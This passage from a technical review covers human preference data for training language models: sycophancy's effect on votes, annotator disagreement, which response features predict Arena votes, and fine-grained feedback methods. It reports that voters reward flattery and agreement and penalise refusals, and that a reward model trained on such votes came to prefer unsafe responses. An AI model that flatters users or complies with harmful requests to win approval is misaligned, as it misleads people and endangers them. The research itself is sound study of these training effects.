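In 49,383 of the decisive votes, a language model scored each side on how well it achieved the user's goal, which Prolific calls substance, and on how sycophantic it was. The table gives odds ratios. A ratio of 1.49 means that a lead of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of winning by 1.49, which raises an even chance to 60%. The second column adjusts for each model's overall strength.

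| Feature | All votes pooled | Allowing for model strength |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | 1.49 (60%) | 1.28 (56%) |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 (57%) | 1.12 (53%) |

Flattery and substance both help a model win, and substance helps more. Prolific argues that a reward model trained on the pooled votes would learn to reward flattery more than twice as much as its real effect warrants. It attributes the excess to weak models that happen to be sycophantic. That explanation seems backwards, because weak models lose more often, which would make flattery look less successful in the pooled votes. The pooled figure can exceed the adjusted figure only if the more sycophantic models tended to be stronger. If they were stronger partly because people enjoy flattery, the adjusted figure understates flattery's effect.

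The HelpSteer2 reasons, 1.4% of which mentioned sycophancy, differ from this result but don't contradict it. Those annotators had detailed guidelines and judged answers to other people's questions. Like the passers-by who judged stockings, they may also have left out some of what influenced them.

### Where annotators disagree

Published datasets usually show less disagreement than the annotators did. In HelpSteer2-Preference, agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88 after Wang and colleagues dropped outlying annotations and pairs without a clear winner. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the individual annotations behind HelpSteer2 and another dataset, MultiPref. They counted a pair as divided if annotators disagreed about the winner, unless every preference was slight or a tie. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided.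 In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and judged what had caused each split. A split could have several causes. The table lists the main causes.

| Apparent cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | A 356-word and a 53-word answer on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
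| Formatting | A numbered list or headings for a comparison of two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one model describes itself and the other imitates the screen | 20% | 22% |
| Errors | One response contains a mistake | 14% | 24% |
| Taste in creative writing | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | Whether to list acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically | 16% | 0% |
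| Technical level | A simpler and a more technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes, but their evidence is only moderate. They inferred the causes from the responses without asking the annotators, and when three of the researchers independently classified the same pairs, their agreement was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They may also have missed some errors. If a long answer with a hidden mistake split the annotators, a researcher who didn't spot the mistake would probably attribute the split to length.

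In HelpSteer2, verbosity had almost no correlation with helpfulness, yet length was the most common apparent cause of disagreement. If some people prefer longer answers and others prefer shorter ones, their weights cancel out in the average. A weight near zero can therefore mean either that people don't care about an attribute or that many care about it in opposite directions.

#### Reward models on divided pairs

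Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found that they gave different scores to two responses even when annotators disagreed about which was better. A model that reflected its annotators would give such responses similar scores. One model, trained to predict the average helpfulness rating on a five-point scale, gave scores that differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most called a tie. The average difference was 1.22 when annotators disagreed and 1.34 when there were strong preferences on both sides.

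The gap between the two scores was therefore useless for finding divided pairs. When a divided pair was compared with one on which annotators agreed, the divided pair had the smaller gap slightly less than half the time. This held for Bradley–Terry models too, and training on every individual label instead of the majority verdict didn't help. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model from the HelpSteer2-Preference project, the divided pair had the smaller gap only 40% of the time.

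AI judges had a similar problem. With the instructions that the Arena-Hard benchmark uses, a judge picked a winner about as often in MultiPref pairs where annotators disagreed (73.8%) as in those where they agreed (73.1%). When annotators disagreed about whether a model should have refused a request, the judge usually preferred the response that complied (68% of cases, compared with 18% for the refusal).

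Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each response, as Siththaranjan and colleagues had done, but their version also learned from ties and from the strength of each preference. On MultiPref, it identified the divided pair 61.5% of the time and predicted individual verdicts about as well as an ordinary reward model (66.4% against 66.3%). The earlier method scored 54.9% and 53.3% on the same two tasks. A third design, which predicted how many annotators would give each helpfulness score, scored 64.8% at finding divided pairs in HelpSteer2. Developers can use these models to flag contentious verdicts, but the models miss many of them, and their scores don't show why annotators disagree.

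### What disagreement shows about weights

A divided vote may suggest that people weigh attributes differently, and a case in *JudgeProfile* (2026) seems to fit that explanation. Seven people compared two responses, and all seven said that A had more caveats and B was more direct. Two preferred A overall and five preferred B. Since all seven noticed both differences, the split can't be due to some of them missing one.

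Even here, the votes don't show that the seven people gave caution and directness different weights. When 21 AI judges compared the same responses on many other qualities, 16 called A wordier and 19 thought B followed the instructions better. The seven people could have split over one of those qualities instead. We could attribute the split to different weights only if we knew that they agreed on how the responses compared on every quality that mattered to them.

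Most divided pairs lack such information, so several explanations remain. Two annotators might read an ambiguous request differently, one might notice an error that the other misses, or they might notice the same things and value them differently. Agreement is no easier to interpret, because everyone who notices the relevant differences should choose a dominant response, whatever their weights. In the earlier bread example, both sets of weights led 62% of annotators to choose A, so two annotators chosen at random from the same group would disagree 47% of the time, whichever group it was.

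Asking the same people again can at least separate lasting disagreements between annotators from changes in each person's judgment. If 62% of annotators always choose A and the rest always choose B, each person's two verdicts will always match. If instead every annotator has a 62% chance of choosing A on each occasion, one person's two verdicts will match only 53% of the time, as often as verdicts from two different people.

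Prolific had not run such a test when it reported the 66% limit, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small one. Its participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair used personal information about them. Ten people returned three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same response as before in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% when they had first called a response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

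With 75 comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be from 57% to 79%, and the range should be wider because only ten people took part. The gap between "much" and "slightly" could also be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless tested their reward models only on pairs that participants had marked "much better", because the other verdicts seemed too inconsistent.

Two verdicts from the same person on the same pair of responses would agree 68% of the time if each matched that person's lasting preference 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Someone who knew those preferences perfectly would then predict 80% of verdicts. If HUMAINE participants were about as consistent, which is a large assumption because their task was different, changes of mind would explain only part of the gap between Prolific's 66% and perfect prediction.

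The repeat test can't show how much of the disagreement between people is lasting, because participants judged answers to their own questions and no two people judged the same pair. Measuring that would require several people to judge the same pairs twice. Even lasting disagreement wouldn't prove that people weigh qualities differently, since an annotator who doesn't know that 60 °C kills yeast will probably miss the error both times.

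## Which features of a response predict human votes

Researchers can also estimate weights without asking voters to rate separate qualities. They take many existing votes, describe how the two responses in each pair differ, and work out which differences predict the winner. Someone other than the voter usually writes the descriptions, so they don't just repeat the voter's overall impression.

Researchers usually use logistic regression, which applies the weighted-sum formula from the theory section in reverse. They know the feature differences between the two responses and the votes, and the regression finds the weights that make those votes most probable. Each weight, or coefficient, estimates how much a lead on one feature raises the log-odds of winning when the responses are equal on every other feature in the regression.

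Suppose one response is longer than the other in each of 800 pairs. In 600 of them the longer response is also more complete, and it wins 65% of the votes. In the other 200 it is less complete, and it wins 40%. The longer response wins 59% of the votes overall, mostly because it is usually more complete. In a logistic model, the weights of length and completeness add up to 0.62, the log-odds of 65%, and the weight of length minus that of completeness is −0.41, the log-odds of 40%. The weight of length is therefore 0.11 and that of completeness is 0.51. A longer but equally complete response would win 53% of the time.

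### What an error costs

The most direct estimates of how well errors predict votes come from Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*. They drew 5,240 pairs from Chatbot Arena, excluding ties and multi-turn conversations, and sorted them into 11 scenarios, such as advice, coding and unsafe requests. They compared the responses on 29 properties, including politeness, length and richness of information. GPT-4-Turbo supplied nearly all the ratings. It also listed the errors in each response and classed them as minor, moderate or severe by how much they affected the response's correctness.

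For each property, the researchers recorded only which response did better or whether the two were equal. They fitted a separate regression for each scenario, first to the human votes and then to the choices of 32 language models, including GPT-4-Turbo itself.

The table's first two numeric columns give the fitted chance, averaged over the scenarios, that a response wins if it has fewer errors of one severity and the pair is otherwise equal. The last two columns apply these figures to a mixed pair, where one response has more errors of that severity but also another advantage that would win it 60% of the votes on its own.

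| Severity | Fewer errors: people | Fewer errors: GPT-4-Turbo | More errors, other advantage: people | More errors, other advantage: GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 49.0% | 50.1% | 61% | 60% |
| Moderate | 52.5% | 58.0% | 58% | 52% |
| Severe | 62.9% | 76.2% | 47% | 32% |

For human voters, a modest advantage easily outweighs a moderate error and nearly makes up for a severe one. If the wrong temperature in the bread pair counts as moderate, Response A can win with only a slightly better diagnosis. A vote for a response is almost no evidence that it has fewer minor errors than the other.

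The mixed-pair columns depend on the assumption that effects add up. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their regression could miss interactions between properties. An error might count more against a response whose main advantage is its expert tone, for example, or less against one that solves the user's problem anyway.

The near-zero weight for minor errors may also understate people's dislike of them. The regression starts from the assumption that every weight is close to zero, and with only 400 pairs in most scenarios to shift the estimates, it could easily miss a weak dislike. The same assumption applied to GPT-4-Turbo's choices, so it doesn't explain why errors counted for more in those.

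A better explanation for part of that gap is that GPT-4-Turbo both marked the errors and chose between the responses. It could detect the errors it marked, while human voters may have missed many of them. Four of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with 85.1% of the detected errors, so most of the errors were probably real. But the human weight combines errors that people missed with errors they noticed and forgave.

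In the advice scenario, which would probably include the bread question, voters most favoured rich information, followed by length and good formatting. Having fewer minor errors was among the three properties they favoured least. When users had expressed an opinion, they liked responses that supported it more than responses with any other property. They clearly disliked responses that admitted a limit, especially after an unsafe request or in casual conversation.

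Similar analyses of other tasks found less consistent results. *DecipherPref* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2023) examined human comparisons of summaries released by OpenAI. The features people liked most varied with the task and the type of text, but people consistently disliked summaries that were too short, strayed from the point or included invented facts. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduced PROFILE, a method for comparing the preferences of people and language models. The models favoured much the same features as people when judging responses, but quite different ones when writing them.

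### Finding features without a list

A regression can't find the effect of a property that nobody thought to include. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, let a program find the features instead. Their method has four steps:

1. An embedding model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers subtract one response's list from the other's, which leaves a description of how the two differ.
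2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild these differences from only 32 features, using about four of them for any one pair. This restriction pushes each feature towards a single recognisable contrast.
3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the contrast in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results don't match its values.
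4. A logistic regression estimates how each feature affects the vote, holding the difference in length fixed.

Step 4 analyzes the features one at a time, so unlike Li and colleagues' weights, these effects don't hold the other features fixed. If responses with headings also tend to be more direct, the measured effect of headings includes some of the effect of directness.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets: votes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), upvotes on Reddit comments, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels (HH-RLHF), two collections of conversations about values (PRISM and Community Alignment), a safety dataset (PKU-SafeRLHF), and the preference data for the open model Tulu 3. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, because correctness may dominate those votes and embeddings probably don't capture it. Accuracy's absence from the results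 is therefore not evidence that voters don't care about it.

The researchers predicted votes from the features combined and compared the results with those of an ordinary reward model. They measured both by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ordering of the pairs. Across five of the datasets, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, so a few readable features gave about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The share was 93% on Arena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, possibly because response quality in HH-RLHF depends more on the prompt, which the features ignore.

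#### Opposite preferences in different datasets

The table gives some of the effects in percentage points. Each effect is a response's predicted chance of winning when it shows the feature more than its rival does, minus its predicted chance when the rival shows it more. For example, an effect of −31 could mean a 34% chance in the first case and a 65% chance in the second.

| Dataset | Feature | Effect on win rate |
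|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

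Arena voters voted against refusals, while the HH-RLHF labels counted against responses that went along with harmful requests. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Arena, but less likely in HH-RLHF. Part of the reason is presumably that Arena voters typed the requests themselves and wanted answers, whereas many HH-RLHF annotators were told to pick the more harmful response, which Anthropic then treated as the rejected one. A developer who merges these datasets gives the reward model contradictory labels for the same kind of difference between responses.

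Most of the refusals on Arena were justified. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, they found one response correctly refusing a toxic request while the other often produced unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe response.

#### Changing the votes

The researchers then trained a small Llama reward model on the Arena votes and measured its safety with RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%. The model scored 8.9%, so it had learned to prefer unsafe responses. After they reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model, its safety score rose to 46.2%, without a clear loss in other areas such as mathematics and following instructions.

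Because the researchers changed only the labels, the result is good evidence that those votes caused much of the unsafe scoring. It also shows that developers can use a readable feature to find the labels responsible. However, the safety score was still below 50%, and the correction replaced the voters' preferences with the researchers' own judgement. That is easy to defend for toxic requests but would be harder for a preference about tone or politics.

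### Differences that the pairs never contain

Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences from expressed ones. A preference is measurable if it concerns a feature that differs between the responses in at least some pairs, and it is expressed if that feature also predicts the votes. As the theory section explained, votes can't be used to estimate the weight of a feature that never differs.

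The first three steps of the method don't use the votes, so a developer can check what a dataset can measure before paying anyone to label it. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but the two datasets can measure different things. PRISM's responses came from 21 different models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the topic at all. Community Alignment asked one model for four responses reflecting diverse values, and these differed in substance, such as whether they suggested practical steps or a change of attitude.

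A reward model can therefore learn a good deal from PRISM votes about when to engage with a question on abortion, but much less about choosing between practical steps and a change of attitude, because few PRISM pairs offer that choice.

Even when a feature does vary, its weight may apply only to the prompts in the dataset. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked. General hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability on all prompts, including those from people who want to reduce their emissions.

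### Arena's correction for style

Arena uses votes to rank models, and a model that writes long, neatly formatted answers could rank higher than the content of its answers deserves. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction called style control. It adds four style features to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s(A) − s(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here s is the strength of the model that wrote each response. The z terms are the differences in length and in the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages, and the γ terms are their coefficients. LMSYS divided each difference by the total for both responses and then normalised it. A 20-token gap therefore matters much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or parts of words).

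The table compares three versions of the regression. The last column comes from LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published in April 2025, which appears to contain the site's latest public coefficients.

| Feature | Formatting only, 2024 | Length and formatting, 2024 | With emoji and tone added, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Not included | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
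| Headers | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.014 |

Length is by far the strongest of these features. A one-unit lead in length on the normalised scale raises an even chance of winning to about 56%. The correction moved GPT-4o-mini from sixth place to eleventh and Claude 3 Opus from sixteenth to tenth.

The coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 when LMSYS added length to the regression. Answers with lists tend to be longer, so the earlier coefficient included some of the effect of length. Leaving out any feature can distort the other coefficients in this way. Prolific's odds ratio for sycophancy shrank for a similar reason when Prolific controlled for model strength.

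Shared credit also helps reconcile these small coefficients with the 19-point advantage that Movva and colleagues found for formatting on Arena. They treated headings, lists and bold text as one feature, while LMSYS divided the credit among three. Movva and colleagues also didn't control for model strength, so if stronger models format their answers more, some of the 19 points reflects better content. Neither result is wrong, but they give developers different estimates of how much voters like formatting.

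Arena still publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena noticed in August 2025 that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and switched the search leaderboard back to the plain Bradley–Terry model while it investigated. In May 2026, Arena added terms for two biases in votes collected during ongoing conversations. Voters favoured the response on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to.

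### Why a coefficient may not be a cause

A regression on existing votes can show that longer answers win more often, even after adjusting for the other features it includes, but not that lengthening an answer would win votes. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better. The model-strength term doesn't solve this because it adjusts for a model's average quality, not the quality of each answer.

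Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival voting platform that includes length, formatting and loading time in its regression. Users favoured responses that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may associate a wait with careful thought, but acknowledges that a factor missing from the regression could explain the result. For example, models that reason before answering are slower and may give better answers to hard questions. If that explains the preference, a developer would gain nothing by delaying every answer, and correcting for loading time would wrongly lower the scores of slower models that gave better answers.

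The feature labels can cause problems too, because a language model often supplies them. LMArena had Gemini 2.0 Flash classify the tone of each response and told it to ignore the content of the conversation. LMArena's example of a "very negative" response is a blunt but correct answer that nobody has ever transported Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge. If many responses with this label correct a user's false assumption, the coefficient for negative tone also measures how people feel about being corrected.

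Changing the responses and collecting new votes would test causes better. Li and colleagues did this on a small scale by instructing four models to write responses with either the three properties a judge liked most or the three it liked least. Two of the researchers provided the human judgements by comparing these responses with GPT-4-Turbo's ordinary answers to 80 queries.

Asking models for the most-liked properties raised the win rate by at most 3.75 points, which is three queries out of 80. Asking for the least-liked properties lowered it by between 2.5 and 20 points. The gains may be small because the models already showed the popular properties as much as they usefully could. The large drops are harder to interpret, since admitting limits was often one of the least-liked properties, and a model told to admit its limits may answer fewer questions. The test supports the general direction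 of the coefficients but is much too small to confirm their sizes.

### Average weights and individual voters

All these coefficients are averages over many voters. Community Alignment records which annotator made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could also estimate how much a weight varies from person to person. They assumed each annotator has their own weight for a feature and that these weights follow a bell curve around the average.

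Annotators differed by far the most on whether they liked paragraphs instead of lists. Writing in paragraphs had an average weight of −0.37, so annotators generally preferred lists, but the standard deviation between annotators was 0.42. The researchers estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. A model trained on the average would almost always give them the format they like less.

The same method can show whether a feature's average weight is near zero because people are indifferent to it or because they have opposing tastes. Emphasising outdoor activities had an average weight of −0.02 and a standard deviation of only 0.07, so hardly anyone cared much about it either way. Length was the most common apparent cause of disagreement in HelpSteer2, and a similar analysis could show whether people's weights on it cancel out.

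Accounting for differences between people may not make their votes much easier to predict. Movva and colleagues used up to 16 conversations from each frequent annotator to estimate that person's weight for paragraphs, and kept the other weights at the average. This improved AUC on the person's remaining votes by at most 1.1%. Fitting more weights for each person might help more, but they had too few votes from each annotator to estimate many weights reliably.

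## Feedback on parts of a response: datasets and training results

Regressions on votes give average weights, and only for differences that a person or program has described. A more direct approach is to ask an annotator or AI judge which parts of a response are good and which are bad. Researchers have recorded these judgements in several formats. The table shows what each format might contain for the bread pair if the annotator noticed every problem.

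| Format | Record for A | Record for B |
|---|---|---|
| Preference label | Chosen | Rejected |
| Errors by type | Temperature sentence: factual error | Rambling passages: irrelevant; whole response: incomplete |
| Marked spans with reasons | Liked: the diagnosis, "useful fact"; disliked: "60 °C", "factually wrong" | Disliked: the rambling passages, "too wordy" |
| Edit | "60 °C" becomes "38 °C" | Rambling cut, a sentence on dead yeast added |
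| Scores by sentence and attribute (0–4) | Diagnosis: correctness 4, helpfulness 4; temperature: correctness 0, helpfulness 0 | Most sentences: correctness 4, helpfulness 1 |
| Rubric items | Names dead yeast: yes; avoids advice that kills yeast: no | Names dead yeast: no; avoids advice that kills yeast: yes |

All the formats except the preference label separate A's diagnosis from its water temperature, but they don't show how much the wrong temperature should count against the diagnosis. The annotator makes that trade-off when giving a preference label, while the other formats usually require the developer to choose the weights or leave them to a judge model. None of the formats can record an error that the annotator misses.

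### A reward for each type of error

This line of work largely starts with Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They trained T5-large, a small language model, to answer questions using Wikipedia passages. For about 2,850 training questions, workers marked three types of error in one response:

- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text
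- facts that were wrong or that the passages didn't support
- missing information

Workers rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, so the researchers used larger units. Two workers agreed on whether a sub-sentence (a stretch of text between commas or semicolons) was irrelevant in 83% of cases, on whether a sentence contained a factual error in 92%, and on whether a response was complete in 85%. Some of this agreement is due to chance, since workers called 75% of responses incomplete, and two people who each labeled 75% of responses incomplete at random would agree 62.5% of the time.

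Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each type of error. In standard RLHF, the reward model's score arrives only after the last word, and training has to work out which earlier words earned it. Here, the language model received a reward at the end of each segment:

reward = weight of the error type × (+1 if the reward model finds no error, −1 if it finds one)

The weights were 0.5 for factuality, 0.3 for relevance, and 0.3 for completeness. In Response A, the sentence with the wrong temperature would receive −0.5 for factuality, and each accurate sentence would receive 0.5. The completeness reward came at the end of the response because completeness is a property of the whole response.

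This scheme treats any sentence without a marked error as correct. If an annotator misses the wrong temperature, the reward model learns from that sentence as an example of accurate text. The researchers reduced this risk by giving annotators the passages and a human-written answer to check against.

#### Results on question answering

For comparison, the same workers judged pairs of responses to the same questions, and the researchers used these labels for ordinary RLHF. For each question, marking and correcting one response took a worker about six minutes, as did comparing all six pairs that four responses can form.

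In a human evaluation of 200 questions, the model trained on feedback about separate errors made fewer errors of fact and relevance than the model trained on preferences. The first model's answer was more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, and the two tied in the rest. Compared with the starting model, the preference-trained model made fewer factual errors but produced more irrelevant or repetitive text, a trade-off that a single score can hide.

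When workers judged overall quality, they preferred the model trained on separate errors in 30.5% of cases and the other model in 24.5%. With 200 questions, that difference could easily be due to chance. The method clearly improved the qualities it rewarded, but it is less certain that people liked the answers more.

The preference-based model also had a weak reward model, which predicted the annotators' choices only 57.2% of the time, while the reward model for completeness picked the more complete response 70.9% of the time. Wu and colleagues take this gap as evidence that overall judgements are more ambiguous. They may be right, but a stronger reward model trained on the same preferences might have narrowed the difference in results between the two methods.

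Separate rewards also let the developer see and control the trade-offs. When the researchers raised the weight of relevance from 0.2 to 0.4, answers became about a third shorter, and the share of sentences in which the reward model found no factual error fell from 86% to 76%. When they removed the relevance reward, answers grew from about 102 to 179 words or tokens. The model copied large parts of the passages, because every additional accurate sentence earned a reward and nothing penalised irrelevant ones.

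#### Results on toxicity

The team's other experiment tests more cleanly whether the location of feedback matters. GPT-2 continued prompts that tend to provoke offensive text, and Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector trained on human ratings, provided the reward. In one version, the detector scored only the finished text. In the other, the reward for each sentence was the amount by which it lowered the toxicity score.

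Suppose the toxicity score is 0.1 after one sentence, 0.6 after two and 0.5 after three. The sentence rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and 0.1, which add up to −0.5. The whole-text reward is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The two totals always differ by 1, so they rank complete texts identically. The sentence rewards only add information about where the toxicity came from.

The average toxicity of the worst of four continuations was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the whole-text reward and 0.081 with the sentence rewards. Toxicity also fell faster during training with the sentence rewards. The whole-text version had a penalty three times as strong for drifting from the starting model, which may have limited its improvement. But its text was also less fluent, and a weaker penalty might have made it even less fluent. This is good evidence that showing where the fault is helps when the scores are otherwise the same,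 at least for short texts and a fault that a program can detect.

### Rewriting the parts that annotators dislike

Part-level feedback can also be used to improve the response itself. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked four annotators to read pairs of long answers that Llama 3.1 8B wrote about news articles, Wikipedia pages, restaurant and business reviews, and AI papers. The annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and then chose the better answer.

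The dataset covers 277 responses. Annotators disliked an average of 4.7 passages per response and liked 0.5. Marking and comparing a pair took 455 seconds, only slightly longer than the 419 for a plain comparison, presumably because annotators spent most of the time in both cases reading two long answers.

Llama then received all the annotator's marks and reasons and rewrote each response in steps, fixing one disliked passage at a time from left to right. For Response A, one step might replace 60 °C with a safe temperature and leave the diagnosis unchanged. Each version formed a training pair with the one before it, and the newer version was meant to be a dominant response.

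The researchers trained Llama on several kinds of pairs and had people compare the resulting models' answers. The table lists the models' Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%.

| Training data | Pairs reported | Elo from people | Elo from an AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| Full rewrites, as examples to imitate | – | 1377 | 1353 |
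| Plain preference labels | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and full rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Sample of the stepwise edits | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| All stepwise edits | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

#### How far to trust the comparison

The 169-point lead of stepwise edits over plain labels implies that people would prefer the stepwise model's answer 73% of the time. The 95% interval for the lead runs from 4 to 247 points, or from 51% to 81%. The interval is wide because there were only 263 human comparisons across seven models and 40 prompts, about 13 for each pair of models. The lead was larger in the AI judge's 2,898 comparisons, at 253 points (interval 207 to 291). It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that stepwise edits beat plain labels, but how strongly people prefer them is still uncertain.

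The methods differed in more than their pairs. Before training on edited pairs, the researchers fine-tuned Llama to imitate the full rewrites, but skipped this step for plain labels because no rewrites would exist in that setting. Imitation alone didn't improve the model (1377 against 1383), so it probably explains little of the gap, although it may have prepared the model for the later training.

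The training formula differed too. The researchers tried four formulas on each kind of pair and kept the one that did best on separate validation data, which was DPO for plain labels and a variant called APO-down for the edited pairs. Giving each method its best formula is reasonable, particularly since DPO could fail badly on the nearly identical stepwise pairs, but it means the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of feedback.

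The number of plain pairs is also unclear. The paper reports 277 pairs for every method except the full stepwise one. But a plain comparison uses two responses, so 277 annotated responses can form only about 138 such pairs. Either the plain-label method used comparisons from outside this set or it had about half as much data as the paper reports.

The success of stepwise edits doesn't seem to come from having more pairs, however, since a sample of 277 pairs did almost as well as all 1,303. If most of the extra pairs add little, this also weakens the argument that the method is efficient because it yields more than nine times as many pairs per hour.

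Annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better (0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but hardly at all on which exact passages to mark and why. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that this low agreement isn't real disagreement, because annotators didn't have to mark every fault and might accept each other's marks. This is plausible, and the fact that annotators could leave faults unmarked is also a good reason not to treat an unmarked passage as good.

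#### What the marks contributed

In this method, the marks only guide the rewriting and are never given to the language model as rewards. Llama then trains on ordinary pairs of a better and a worse response. Pairs of an original and its full rewrite, which differ in many places, did nearly as well as pairs that differ by a single edit. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from having better responses, and little of it from isolating each change.

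It is also uncertain how much the human marks improved the rewrites. Llama might have written better answers if the researchers had only asked it to revise. Testing this would require another set of pairs in which Llama revised its answers without seeing any marks.

### Better responses or located feedback

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, measured the two effects separately. Because people find mixed pairs hard to compare, the researchers took rejected responses from an existing dataset and had them improved with as few changes as possible. Human editors could make these changes, but in the experiment the language model Claude 2 made them.

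Their reward model gives each token its own reward, and a response's score is the average:

R = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

If the edited and original responses have the same length and the unchanged tokens keep the same rewards, those rewards cancel when the two scores are compared, so training depends only on the changed tokens. Training on an edit from "60 °C" to "38 °C" in Response A would lower the reward for "60" and raise it for "38", without affecting the reward for the diagnosis. This is an approximation, since a token's reward also depends on the text before it.

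Claude compared answers from the trained 7-billion-parameter models with those of an older OpenAI model. The model trained with ordinary RLHF won 46.5% of the time. Training on the edited pairs, with a single reward for the whole response, raised this to 51.2%, and adding the token rewards raised it to 51.6%. The edited data therefore produced 4.7 of the 5.1 points gained, and the other 0.4 could be chance, since each win rate has an uncertainty of 1.8 points.

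Even those 4.7 points may not all come from the small edits. Claude was both editor and judge, and may have favoured answers that resembled its own writing. Xu and colleagues also took the result for ordinary RLHF from earlier work rather than rerunning it, so the conditions may have differed. Token rewards did cut the time for reinforcement learning from four hours to two. Together with the toxicity experiment, this suggests that located feedback helps a model learn faster, even when it doesn't make the final model much better.

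#### Scoring every sentence

The opposite test keeps the responses unchanged and adds only scores for their parts. Li, He and colleagues (2025) did this with the HelpSteer2 responses in *2D-DPO*. GPT-4o scored every sentence from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity. Five human evaluators then checked each of 500 sampled annotations. The share accepted by a majority ranged from 84.7% for completeness to 99.4% for safety. People who check an existing score may accept one they wouldn't have given themselves, so these figures probably overstate how closely GPT-4o's scores match human judgment.

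The resulting dataset, HelpSteer-2D, gives a rough idea of what whole-response labels leave out. About 20% of preferred responses contained at least one sentence that scored 0 or 1 for correctness, and 82% of rejected responses had at least one sentence with the highest correctness score.

Ordinary DPO treats the good and bad sentences in a preferred response alike. 2D-DPO multiplies each sentence's contribution by a weighted sum of its five scores, with correctness weighted most heavily at 0.4. It uses the same number of sentences from each response, taking the best from the preferred response and the worst from the rejected one.

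This reduces the problem in the bread pair but doesn't remove it. In the published code, the multiplier ranges from 1 for the worst possible sentence to 2 for a perfect one. B rambles and probably has more sentences than A, so the method would keep all of A's sentences. Training would still push the model towards recommending 60 °C, though less strongly than towards the diagnosis.

The gains over DPO were small. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers to difficult prompts, the win rate rose from 29.4% to 30.3% for a Qwen model and from 25.9% to 27.0% for a Llama model, with an uncertainty of about two points. The rise was larger, from 3.7% to 6.9%, for a Llama model with no earlier preference training. Even these gains don't come only from locating the good and bad parts of a response, because GPT-4o's scores reflect more of its knowledge than a plain label does.

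### Rubrics and checklists

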